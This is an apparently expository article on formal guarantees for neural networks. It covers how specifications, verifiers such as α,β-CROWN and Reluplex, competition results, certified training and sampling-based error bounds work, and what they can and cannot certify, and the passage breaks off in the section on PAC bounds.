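# Formal guarantees of correctness and fairness for neural networks: what they can and cannot certify

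## What a guarantee about a learned system says

A formal guarantee about a learned system is a theorem that a particular neural network, or a larger system containing one, has a stated property under stated assumptions. Computer scientists have proved such theorems about image classifiers and about networks that advise aircraft how to avoid each other, and they have worked out how to write similar ones about lending and hiring. The methods come from program verification, the branch of computer science that proves things about ordinary software. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) trace much of the interest to a paper by Szegedy and colleagues, which showed that an accurate network could assign an image to a different class after changes too small for a person to notice.

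The usefulness of such a theorem depends on its exact wording, which is easier to follow with a network small enough to work through by hand.

### What a network computes

A neural network is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers. A photograph goes in as pixel values, a loan application as age, salary and so on. The output is a score for each possible class, or a single estimate such as a price. A classifier's answer is the class with the highest score, written argmax. The network computes its output through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum z through a simple fixed function. The usual choice in this field is ReLU, which outputs max(0, z), so positive sums pass through unchanged and negative ones become zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases, which nobody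 sets by hand, until the outputs fit a set of examples.

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, gives a network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms always add up to x₂, and the first adds the difference whenever x₁ is larger. So this network computes the larger of its two inputs, exactly. Bollig then keeps the layout and changes the weights:

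N(x₁, x₂) = 0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07

It is now much harder to see what the function does. It outputs 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). These again look like the larger of the two inputs, slightly off, roughly what one would expect from a network that had learned the task from examples.

The network does well with those three pairs as a test set, and every answer is within 0.21 of the right one. But for the input (0, −5), only the third hidden unit is active, and the network outputs 5.07 when the larger number is 0. All the test inputs were positive, so the test score could not have revealed the problem. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that accuracy, precision and recall measure performance on the examples tried and prove nothing about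 other inputs. There may be many other inputs, and Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) add in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that they can include ones that turn up often in use. In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) reproduce a dashboard-camera picture in which turning a single pixel green changes the network's answer from a red traffic light to a green one, though they concede that the example is arguably artificial.

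Networks rarely run alone. A hybrid learning system combines learned components with explicit rules, logic, controllers or monitors. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a common arrangement, in which an ordinary program needs some function that nobody knows how to write, and a network f approximates it. An encoder turns the objects the program deals with into numbers for f, and a decoder turns the outputs back into something the program can use. A proof about the whole program then needs three steps:

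1. The network f has some property.
2. Any network with that property, once wrapped in the encoder and decoder, does the job that the program needs done.
3. Any component that does that job makes the whole program behave as required.

Only step 1 concerns the network's weights. Other hybrid systems put the explicit part after the network. A shield, for example, replaces the network's proposed action when a rule or model indicates that it could be unsafe.

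### The parts of a guarantee

For every pair of real numbers between 0 and 10, Bollig's second network provably outputs a value within 0.86 of the larger number.

The proof is short. On that square of inputs, the sum inside the first hidden unit never goes below zero. The other two units switch between zero and positive values along the lines x₂ = x₁/11.3 and x₂ = x₁, which cut the square into three pieces. On each piece the error (the output minus the larger input) is a linear function, so its extreme values lie at the corners. Of the five corners, (10, 0) has the largest error, with the network outputting 10.853 instead of 10.

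Any guarantee has the same five parts as this one: an object, a property, a range of inputs, assumptions, and a strength. The object here is the function with exactly these weights, so the theorem no longer applies to the network after retraining. The property is that the error is at most 0.86. The range of inputs is the square from 0 to 10, so the bad result at (0, −5) does not contradict the theorem because that point lies outside the square. The theorem assumes that the arithmetic is exact. It holds with certainty, but many guarantees, usually because they rely on a random sample, hold only with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number fixed in advance.

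The property and the range together make up the specification. Verification papers usually write it as a precondition P on the inputs and a postcondition Q on the outputs:

for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

### Four shapes of specification

Bollig explains why nobody formally specifies that an image classifier must recognise dogs. Someone would have to define mathematically which grids of pixels show a dog, and anyone who could do that would probably not need the network. Researchers therefore specify what they can write down. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), a paper about a verification tool, gives this as the reason the field has concentrated on local robustness, a property that makes sense for any kind of input.

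Local robustness is a property of each input in a region. Fix one input x, say a photograph of a stop sign, and a distance ε. The specification is

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x)

where ‖x′ − x‖ measures how far apart the two inputs are. With one common measure, the formula covers every image in which no pixel has changed by more than ε, in any combination. Some authors, Kwiatkowska and Zhang among them, put the correct label on the right-hand side in place of the predicted one, which makes the property stronger.

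A forbidden output has the same shape but needs no starting example. The standard case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Its networks take five measurements of the distance, angles and speeds between the aircraft and an intruder, and output one of five advisories. One of its specifications reads: if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the advisory is not "clear of conflict". In symbols,

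for all x in A: argmax f(x) ≠ clear of conflict

where A is the set of measurements that fit the description. The engineers could write this because each input is a physical quantity. A pixel has no such meaning by itself, which is why, as Singh and colleagues note, properties that cover a whole class of situations are hard to formulate for vision.

Other specifications compare pairs of inputs. Monotonicity is the simplest:

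for all x, x′ that differ only in feature i: xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ ⇒ f(x) ≤ f(x′)

If two loan applicants differ only in their existing debt, the one with more debt must not receive the lower risk score. Regulation imposes constraints like this in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support, according to Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*. Individual fairness, the requirement that people who are alike in relevant respects receive alike outputs, also compares pairs. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues formalised it in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) as what mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition:

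for all x, y: D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) is the set of probabilities with which person x receives each outcome, D measures how far apart two such sets are, and d measures how different the two people are for the purpose at hand. If d is 0.05 for two loan applicants, their chances of getting a loan may differ by at most five percentage points. Somebody has to supply d, and *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) asks what it means for two people to be similar.

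Verification researchers call specifications of this kind relational, or hyperproperties. Another example is global robustness, which extends local robustness from one chosen input to all inputs and is the main example in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026). Near the boundary between two classes, a classifier always gives different answers for some inputs that are very close together, so one version of global robustness lets the network abstain there. Going from single inputs to pairs is fairly mechanical. Wurm shows, for monotonicity and for the fairness requirement that changing a protected attribute does not change the decision, that one can place two copies of the network side by side, constrain how their inputs are related, and check a property of the combined network.

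Specifications about a distribution concern how often something happens. A bound on the error rate has the form

Pr[f(x) ≠ y] ≤ ε, for (x, y) drawn from D

where D is now the population of cases, each with its correct answer y. Group fairness requires that a chosen statistic be about equal across groups. With the approval rate as the statistic,

|Pr[f(x) = approve | group a] − Pr[f(x) = approve | group b]| ≤ τ

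A bank that approves 41% of women and 43% of men satisfies this for τ = 0.03. In practice people have only a sample from D, so the certificate normally takes the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate is at most ε". Here ε limits how often the network errs, while δ limits how often the sampling procedure would produce a false bound. Neither guarantees a correct output for any particular input, and a network with a 1% error rate may fail on every input of some rare kind. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, warns that guarantees of this sort can miss rare events and are brittle under distribution shift, where the data met in use differ from the data behind the guarantee.

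Finally, a specification can describe behaviour over time. A controller reads the state s of some machine, acts, reads the new state, and so on. Write g for the model of how the machine responds:

sₜ₊₁ = g(sₜ, f(sₜ)), and if s₀ is in S₀ then sₜ is in S for every t

S₀ is the set of permitted starting states, and S is the set of safe states. For a quadrotor, S might be all the states in which it is below the ceiling. Infinitely many steps cannot be checked one by one, so control engineers look for a set I that contains S₀, lies inside S, and has the property that one step from any state in I ends in I. By induction, the machine then never leaves I. This reduces the problem to proving a property of each single input, that g(s, f(s)) is in I for all s in I. The guarantee covers the network together with g, so it does not account for gusts of wind if g leaves them out.

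### Verifiers, certificates and counterexamples

Checking five corners by hand is not enough for a network with a million weights. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and tries to prove or refute that the network meets the specification. It can return "proved", "refuted" or "unknown".

A verifier is sound if every "proved" it returns is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property in its scope. Neither quality is much use alone, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound and one that always returned "proved" would be complete. Working verifiers are sound but often give up completeness for speed, typically by computing a set that contains all the network's possible outputs and some it can't produce. If every output in this larger set is acceptable, the property holds. If not, the verifier returns "unknown", which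 is not evidence for or against the network, because the unacceptable outputs may be ones it can't produce. Dolcetti and colleagues describe the result as false alarms but no missed violations.

A certificate is a result that establishes a property. It may be a proof, a computed bound such as the 0.86 above, or a bound with a stated confidence. A counterexample is a concrete input on which the specification fails. For example, the input (10, 0) would refute a claim that Bollig's second network stays within 0.5 of the larger number on the same square, and anyone can confirm this by running the network once. Confirming that no counterexample exists is much harder. One must either trust the verifier, which is complicated software, or have it write out its proof for a separate, simpler program to check.

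### A true theorem that is no use

A lender's network that refuses every application is useless, yet it satisfies several formal guarantees, each with a one-line proof. No change to an input can alter its answer, so it is locally robust at every input and at every distance. Its score is constant and therefore never falls, so it is monotone. Any two applicants face identical odds, so D(M(x), M(y)) is zero and the network satisfies individual fairness for any d. It approves 0% of women and 0% of men, so their approval rates are equal. Its false positive rate, the share of people who should be refused but whom it approves, is also zero in every group.

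Researchers therefore measure accuracy as well. They report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved locally robust at a stated distance. This works on a test set, where every input comes with its correct label, but inputs in use have no labels. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. They point out that a robustness certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different class, so it can hold just as well for an input that the network has misclassified, including one that an attacker has already altered. They suggest that today's certificates may offer more "security theater" than security. Their criticism is of how people interpret certificates, and the theorems are still true. A certificate for a photograph shows that no image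 within ε of it receives a different class, but it does not show that the class is right.

### Three gaps between the theorem and the world

Even an informative theorem may not establish what people want to know. The specification may not match the intention behind it, the inputs that arrive may differ from those in the model, or the deployed network may differ from the theoretical one.

The gap between specification and intention is much older than neural networks. The newsletter Computer Things observes that "correct" means free of bugs in everyday speech, while in formal methods it means that the code conforms to a specification. Smith (1985) illustrated the gap with a program for factoring numbers in *The Limits of Correctness*, a talk for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. The specification requires the program, given C, to produce A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the program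 returns 1 and 14. It returns 1 and the number itself for every input, and the proof of its correctness is valid. If the specification is changed to rule out 1 as an answer, a program that returns −1 and −14 still satisfies it. Smith concluded that such proofs establish only that two formal descriptions agree, and wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency". He also granted that attempting a proof often reveals such mistakes.

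Smith's specification was too weak, but a specification can also be too strict. Wurm's example for networks is the requirement that the output not depend at all on some private part of the input. If the private part correlates with anything in the training data, a trained network will fail this test, typically by a margin too small to matter. Practitioners want the output not to depend appreciably on the private part, which is a different property and generally harder to check.

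Smith opened the talk with a case in which real inputs differed from the modelled ones. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, a possibility the designers had not foreseen. A proof that the software met its specification would have made no difference, since there is no reason to think the specification would have mentioned the moon.

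This gap is wide for neural networks because, for most tasks, nobody can define the set of inputs the network will receive. Cordeiro and colleagues write that the usual substitute is a collection of small regions around the training examples. A real input can fall outside all of them. The regions may also cover the wrong kinds of change. *Science of Safe AI* contrasts the small bounded pixel changes that researchers study with the rain, fog and tampering that cameras encounter. On the output side, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a paper on binding commitments for AI agents, notes that a payment recorded within budget does not establish that the service charged no additional fees.

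The same is true outside computing. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, compares such proofs to those of physics since Newton, which are also theorems about mathematical models. Physicists use the models to make predictions, which they then check. By the same reasoning, someone who wants to rely on a guarantee about a network needs evidence, from outside the proof, that the model fits.

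The last gap is between the theoretical network and the deployed one. Most verifiers reason about a function on real numbers, but the deployed network performs the same calculation in rounded arithmetic on particular hardware, where even the order of the additions can affect the result. The standard file format for giving networks to verifiers does not record that order, and Cordeiro and colleagues report that most publications assume that a guarantee about the converted file extends to the original network. The difference will often be harmless. For example, the bound of 0.86 on Bollig's network leaves a little room above the true worst case of 0.853, though a rounding error in the last decimal place could break a bound of exactly 0.853.

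## Proofs that cover every input in a region

The proof about Bollig's second network took five corners and a few lines of arithmetic. A larger network can have far too many linear pieces to list, so verifiers begin with bounds that are quick and rough, and do more work only where those fail. A network with two hidden units is enough to show every step:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ both between −1 and 1

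Suppose someone wants a proof that y ≤ 2.5 for all these inputs. The statement is true because the largest value of y is 2, which the network outputs at every point where x₁ = 1, such as (1, 0).

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, carries the range of each input forward through the network. The two hidden units compute z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ before applying ReLU. Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so z₁ and z₂ lie between −2 and 2. After ReLU, both units output something between 0 and 2, so y lies between 0 and 4.

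This bound is sound, and computing it takes little more computation than running the network a couple of times. But 4 is more than 2.5, so a verifier that stopped here would return "unknown". The bound is loose because the intervals ignore how the two sums are related. To get z₁ = 2, x₂ must be 1, and to get z₂ = 2, x₂ must be −1, so the two units can't both output 2. In a deep network this kind of error tends to grow from layer to layer.

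### Linear bounds

A better method keeps the inputs as variables for longer. ReLU is not linear, but between −2 and 2 its graph never rises above the straight line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2):

ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 2)/2

Applying this to both units gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The x₂ terms cancel, which was impossible after the interval method turned them into ranges. The bound drops from 4 to 3, which is still not good enough.

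In general, if z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a lower bound, and a verifier can adjust α to get the tightest final bound. The α in the name of α,β-CROWN, the strongest current verifier, refers to these slopes.

A unit whose sum z has the same sign across the whole region needs no approximation, because it outputs either z throughout or 0 throughout. Researchers call such units stable and the rest unstable. The first hidden unit in Bollig's second network is stable on the square from 0 to 10, but both units here are unstable.

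### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits the problem into cases by the sign of an unstable unit's sum. The unit is linear within each case, so its error disappears.

| Case | Bound on y | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No split | x₁ + 2 ≤ 3 | unknown |
| z₁ < 0 | (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 ≤ 2 | proved |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 ≤ 3 | unknown |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ < 0 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 | proved |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ ≤ 2 | proved |

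The first split proves y ≤ 2.5 only for z₁ < 0. When z₁ ≥ 0, the bound stays at 3 because of the point (1, 1), where the second unit outputs 0 but the straight line used as its upper bound has height 1. Splitting again on the sign of z₂ removes this last approximation. The three proved cases cover the whole square, so y ≤ 2.5 everywhere. They also show that the exact maximum is 2.

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general procedure, which keeps a list of open cases. For each case, a fast method such as linear bounds computes a margin, which in the example is 2.5 minus the bound. A positive margin proves the case. If the margin is negative, the procedure picks another unit, splits the case in two and adds both halves to the list. The property holds when the list is empty. The method is complete because the network is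 linear in any case that specifies every sign, so the bound there is exact and a negative margin means the property is false.

A complete verifier can still be slow. With 50 unstable units there are more than a quadrillion possible sign patterns, and the verification problem is NP-complete, so a verifier may need exponential time in the worst case. Verifiers rely on good bounds to close most branches early. Splitting usually helps, but not at every step, as the case z₁ ≥ 0 shows. Ren and colleagues recorded the searches of α,β-CROWN on five image classifiers and found that more than 97% of the paths for four of the networks, and 72% for the fifth, showed no drop in the margin at any step. They used this pattern to make several splits at once and skip the cases in between, which cut the average running time by 17% to 30%.

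A verifier can also split the input region into smaller boxes and bound each one separately. Cutting the range of x₂ in half gives a linear bound of 8/3 on each half, which is too high, but cutting it into quarters gives at most 2.4, which proves the property. This works well for networks with a handful of inputs, but for a small colour photograph with 3,072 input values, halving the range of every input once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

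A verifier can skip these steps when the property is false and a counterexample is easy to find. For example, it can refute y ≤ 1.5 by starting at (0.5, 0), where y = 1, and following the slope uphill to (1, 0), where y = 2. Most tools search the permitted region this way before they attempt a proof.

### Exact encodings

Another approach is to translate the network into a problem that a general-purpose solver already handles. Mixed-integer programming, for example, maximises a linear expression subject to linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Write h for the output of one of the two units above, and add a switch a that is either 0 or 1:

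h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 2a, h ≤ z + 2(1 − a)

With a = 1 these constraints force h = z, and with a = 0 they force h = 0, so together they describe ReLU exactly. A solver that maximises h₁ + h₂ gets 2. If the solver lets a take any value between 0 and 1, the largest possible h is (z + 2)/2, which is the linear bound from before. Solvers typically begin with this easier problem and then branch on the switches, so the search closely resembles branch and bound over signs.

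Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers decide whether a formula that combines logic and arithmetic has a solution. To prove that y ≤ 2.5 whenever x₁ and x₂ are between −1 and 1, the user asks the solver for a counterexample, which is a pair of inputs in that range with y > 2.5. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the property is proved.

A third exact method computes the full set of possible outputs. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) represents sets of values as "stars", each defined by a centre point, some directions, and linear constraints on how far to go in each direction. A linear layer turns one star into another exactly, but an unstable ReLU unit may split a star in two, so computing time can grow exponentially with the number of unstable units. For large networks, the tool offers a sampling method whose guarantees are only probabilistic.

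### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues introduced Reluplex, an SMT solver for ReLU networks, in 2017. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints. Reluplex lets z and h temporarily violate the rule h = max(0, z), repairs violations one at a time, and splits on a unit's sign only when repeated repairs fail. Its successor, Marabou, also uses simplex and delays splitting in the same way, according to König's *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (2025).

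The test case for Reluplex was ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system from the previous section. It uses 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units in six layers. Each network scores the possible advisories, such as "clear of conflict", and selects the one with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. The four that later work applied to all 45 networks are:

1. If the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold.
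2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the highest score, which would make it the worst option.
3. The example from the previous section, which rules out "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching.
4. If the intruder is directly ahead and moving away, but more slowly than the aircraft, the advisory is not "clear of conflict".

The other six each concern a single network. One of them requires a "strong right" advisory when a nearby intruder approaches from the left.

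The English versions are broader than the formal ones. In property 3, "directly ahead" means a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet and a bearing within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, with both aircraft above certain speeds. A proof of property 3 therefore does not cover what the network advises at 2,000 feet. It also covers only one advisory at a time, while avoiding the intruder depends on the aircraft and controller together, as discussed in a later section.

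The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three tools have since solved all 186 combinations of network and property within a limit of 116 seconds each, producing 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. One of the three, nnenum, completed the proof for the first combination on the list in 1.4 seconds. The counterexamples show that in a quarter of the combinations, the network does not have the property its engineers specified.

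### The annual competition

Researchers have held the verification competition VNN-COMP every year since 2020. Participants propose benchmarks, which are sets of related problems. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and the time limits in a benchmark normally add up to at most six hours. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and an "unknown" or a timeout scores zero. For each benchmark, the organisers rescale the points so that the best tool scores 100.

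For most instances, nobody knows the right answer beforehand. When one tool reports a proof and another a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample to check whether it violates the specification. They do not check the proofs, so a false "proved" can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. Later experiments have shown that tools do make this mistake.

The 2025 competition had 16 benchmarks in its regular track, each of which at least half the participants had voted for, and nine in an extended track. Out of a possible 1,600 points in the regular track, α,β-CROWN scored 1,566.9, NeuralSAT 1,430.2 and PyRAT 1,228.4, while the other four tools scored between 593 and 988. The organisers also computed scores that allowed for tiny rounding differences in the counterexamples, which gave α,β-CROWN the full 1,600.

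The regular track's benchmarks contain 2,699 instances in total. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of them, or about 95%, proving 1,493 and refuting 1,082. That percentage somewhat overstates what verifiers can do, because one benchmark, safeNLP, supplied 1,080 of the instances, and its networks have only about 4,000 parameters (weights and biases) and 30 inputs.

The competition has grown quickly. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak et al., 2024) reported 12 regular and eight extended benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reported 24 regular and six extended benchmarks, with 3,618 instances on 553 networks. The organisers presented the 2026 results on July 24, and α,β-CROWN came first again. *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*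 (Wyllie, 2024) reported that its team had already won four years running by 2024, so it has now won six in a row.

A newcomer, vibecheck, took second place in 2026. Its developers created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT came third and NeuralSAT fourth. SuperSimple, an entry that served as a baseline, finished ninth of 13. It searches for counterexamples, tries linear bounds with adjustable slopes, and then stops without splitting the problem into smaller cases.

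A new version of the specification format, also introduced in 2026, can describe properties that involve several networks or several runs of the same one. Two of the new extended benchmarks use it for ACAS Xu, one of them to check monotonicity. The organisers also tightened the rules for counterexamples, whose inputs must now lie exactly inside the permitted region. If the output violates the specification only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, because the reference software they use to run the networks also rounds its arithmetic.

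The rankings don't show how much the tools differ in which instances they solve. König ran eight verifiers with their default settings on 79 networks that classify small images. On 2,500 instances with ReLU networks and handwritten digits, at least one of the three tools that use graphics processors solved 2,308, but only 948 were solved by all three. If one tool times out, another may still find an answer.

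### Why parameter count misleads

It is tempting to sum up the field's progress by the size of the largest verified network. These results for α,β-CROWN, which Kaulen and colleagues report from 2025, show why that doesn't work:

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | aircraft advisories | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| TLLVerifyBench | synthetic functions | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
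| VGGNet16 | photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet | photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| ViT | photographs | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |

The largest network in the table was easy to verify, while the vision transformers in the ViT benchmark, which are about 2,000 times smaller, had the lowest success rate.

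The number of inputs that can vary is part of the explanation. The biggest TLLVerifyBench networks have 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can cut the input square into small pieces. VGGNet16 takes 150,528 numbers as input, but some of its specifications let only one pixel change.

The size of the region also matters, because enlarging it makes more units unstable. In the two-unit example, suppose x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5. Then neither z₁ nor z₂ can be negative, so both units are stable and y is exactly 2x₁. The verifier finds the exact maximum without splitting.

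The same function can be easy or hard to verify depending on how the network computes it. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network to have more unstable units but the same outputs. Kaulen and colleagues included a benchmark of such networks alongside the originals, and the winner solved 171 of the benchmark's 220 instances.

Success rates also depend on the choice of instances. The ViT benchmark excludes those that a simple method could prove and those where an attack succeeded, so 125 out of 200 is a score on problems picked for their difficulty. Transformers also contain operations other than ReLU that are hard to bound tightly. A claim that a network with 138 million parameters was verified therefore means little unless the reader knows which property was verified and over which region.

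### Training networks so that proofs succeed

How a network was trained strongly affects whether a verifier can prove anything about it. Ordinary training reduces a loss, a measure of how wrong the network's scores are on the training examples. Adversarial training instead reduces the loss on the worst input that a search can find near each example. Because the search can miss the true worst case, the resulting network may withstand attacks and still be hard to verify.

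Certified training builds the bounds into the loss. The interval-based version computes a range for each class score over the region around a training image. It then calculates a worst-case loss, using the bottom of the range for the correct class and the top for every other class. This loss is at least as high as the loss for any image in the region. Minimising it during training moves the weights towards values that give tight interval bounds.

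The two-unit network, for example, has a maximum of 2 but an interval bound of 4. The simpler network 2·ReLU(x₁) has the same maximum and an interval bound of exactly 2, so training that penalises interval bounds would favour it. But its output doesn't depend on x₂. If x₂ carried useful information, the change that makes the network easier to verify also makes it less accurate.

Later methods try to reduce this cost. One common approach blends the two kinds of loss:

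(1 − λ) × (loss on the attacked input) + λ × (interval loss)

A small λ constrains the network less. The ViT benchmark has two transformers, one of which was trained mainly on attacked inputs, with the interval loss added at a weight of just 0.01. The verifier CORA's developers replace the intervals with zonotopes, shapes that can record some of the relations between values that intervals lose.

For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University used recent methods of this kind to train six image classifiers with state-of-the-art certified accuracy. CIFAR-10 consists of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has larger photographs in 200 classes. A distance of 2/255 means that every colour value in the image may move up or down by two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with up to 1,000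 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues give the results:

| Images and distance | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
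| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The best certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 are 66.04% at a distance of 2/255 and 35.49% at 8/255. On TinyImageNet, the best is 28.35%. Training for certification lowers ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the networks with the best certificates get about 84% at 2/255 and 57% at 8/255, while networks trained without regard to certification get well over 95%.

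Verification of the wide network timed out on 14.33% of images at 2/255 but on only 1.32% at 8/255, even though the region is larger. Training for the larger distance produced a network that is easier to analyse but much less accurate.

Timeouts also make the comparison between networks uncertain. At 2/255, the share of images that are correct and robust is between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide network and between 66.04% and 72.62% for the narrower one. The wide network may be more robust, but nobody has proved it within the time limit.

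### What a certified accuracy leaves out

The score of 66.04% comes from proofs about 6,604 particular photographs. Of the other photographs, the network gets 1,646 wrong even when they are unchanged. Up to 658 are undecided, and for the remaining 1,092 or so, some change within the permitted distance makes the network's answer wrong.

The score does not prove anything about photographs outside the test set. If new photographs come from the same source, a similar share of them will probably be correct and robust, but that is a statistical inference. A proof for a new photograph requires running the verifier again, and it would show only that the class is stable.

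The score also does not cover larger changes or changes of another kind. A proof for changes of up to 2/255 does not show what happens at 3/255. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change the colour values along every edge by far more than 2/255, though most people would hardly notice.

Researchers can certify some of these other changes if they can describe them mathematically. The MetaRoom benchmark, for example, covers a camera that moves or turns inside a room, and gives the range of values that each pixel takes as the camera moves. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 94 of the benchmark's 100 instances and refuted five. Each proof covers every camera position in the stated range. The counterexamples are less conclusive, because the specification lets the pixels vary independently, so a counterexample may be an image that no camera position would produce. The range is tiny, with movements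 on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of 0.00025 degrees.

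## Guarantees that rest on random samples

The verifiers in the previous section analyze a network's weights. Other methods run the network many times on random inputs and count the outcomes. They only need to run the network, so they work for any size or design. The results are still theorems, but each contains a probability, whose meaning depends on what the method draws at random.

### Counting failures on a test set

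Suppose engineers test a network on 10,000 random cases and it never fails. Its true failure rate p may still be above zero. A network with failure rate p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% for p = 0.03% and n = 10,000, and lower for any higher p. The engineers can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.03%.

For any confidence level 1 − δ, the bound after n tests without a failure is

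p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ)/n

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If there were k failures, the bound is the largest failure rate p for which the probability of k or fewer failures is at least δ. For example, ten failures in 10,000 tests give an observed rate of 0.1% and an upper bound of 0.17%.

A rate of 0.03% still allows 300 failures a day in a system used a million times a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the engineers would need three million tests without a failure.

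The test cases are chosen at random, and the 95% describes the testing procedure. If many teams tested networks this way, at most 5% of them would compute a bound below the true failure rate. This guarantee is undermined if a team tests several versions of a network and reports only the best result, and such a report would be misleading. For example, if a team builds 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 0.03%, and tests each on 10,000 fresh cases, the chance that at least one version passes every test is 64%.

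The bound also applies only to the average over all cases. If some kind of input turns up once in 10,000 uses, there is a 37% chance that a test set of 10,000 contains none, so a network that always fails on it can still get a perfect score. An attacker also does not choose inputs at random, and can send a single failing input repeatedly.

If we know how the inputs have changed, we can easily calculate how much distribution shift weakens the bound. If no input becomes more than ten times as common in use as it was in testing, the failure rate can rise at most tenfold, to 0.3%. But if 1% of the cases in use are of a kind that never came up in testing, the network might fail on all of them, and the bound rises to 1.03%. The original test data can't show which of these has happened.

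*Science of Safe AI* adds that statistical guarantees are hard to use in reasoning about systems that mix AI with ordinary software. A proof about the ordinary part usually assumes that each component always does its job, and a component that does so 99.97% of the time doesn't satisfy that assumption.

These binomial bounds also underlie statistical fairness guarantees and the sampling-based certificates for language models, which later sections cover.

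### Bounds from the training data

PAC bounds (the letters stand for "probably approximately correct") use the training examples themselves, so nobody has to set data aside for testing. The difficulty is that training selects a network because it fits those examples, so a low training error proves little. The bound has to allow for every network that training could have selected. If b bits are enough to describe any of them, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples,

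error rate ≤ training error + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

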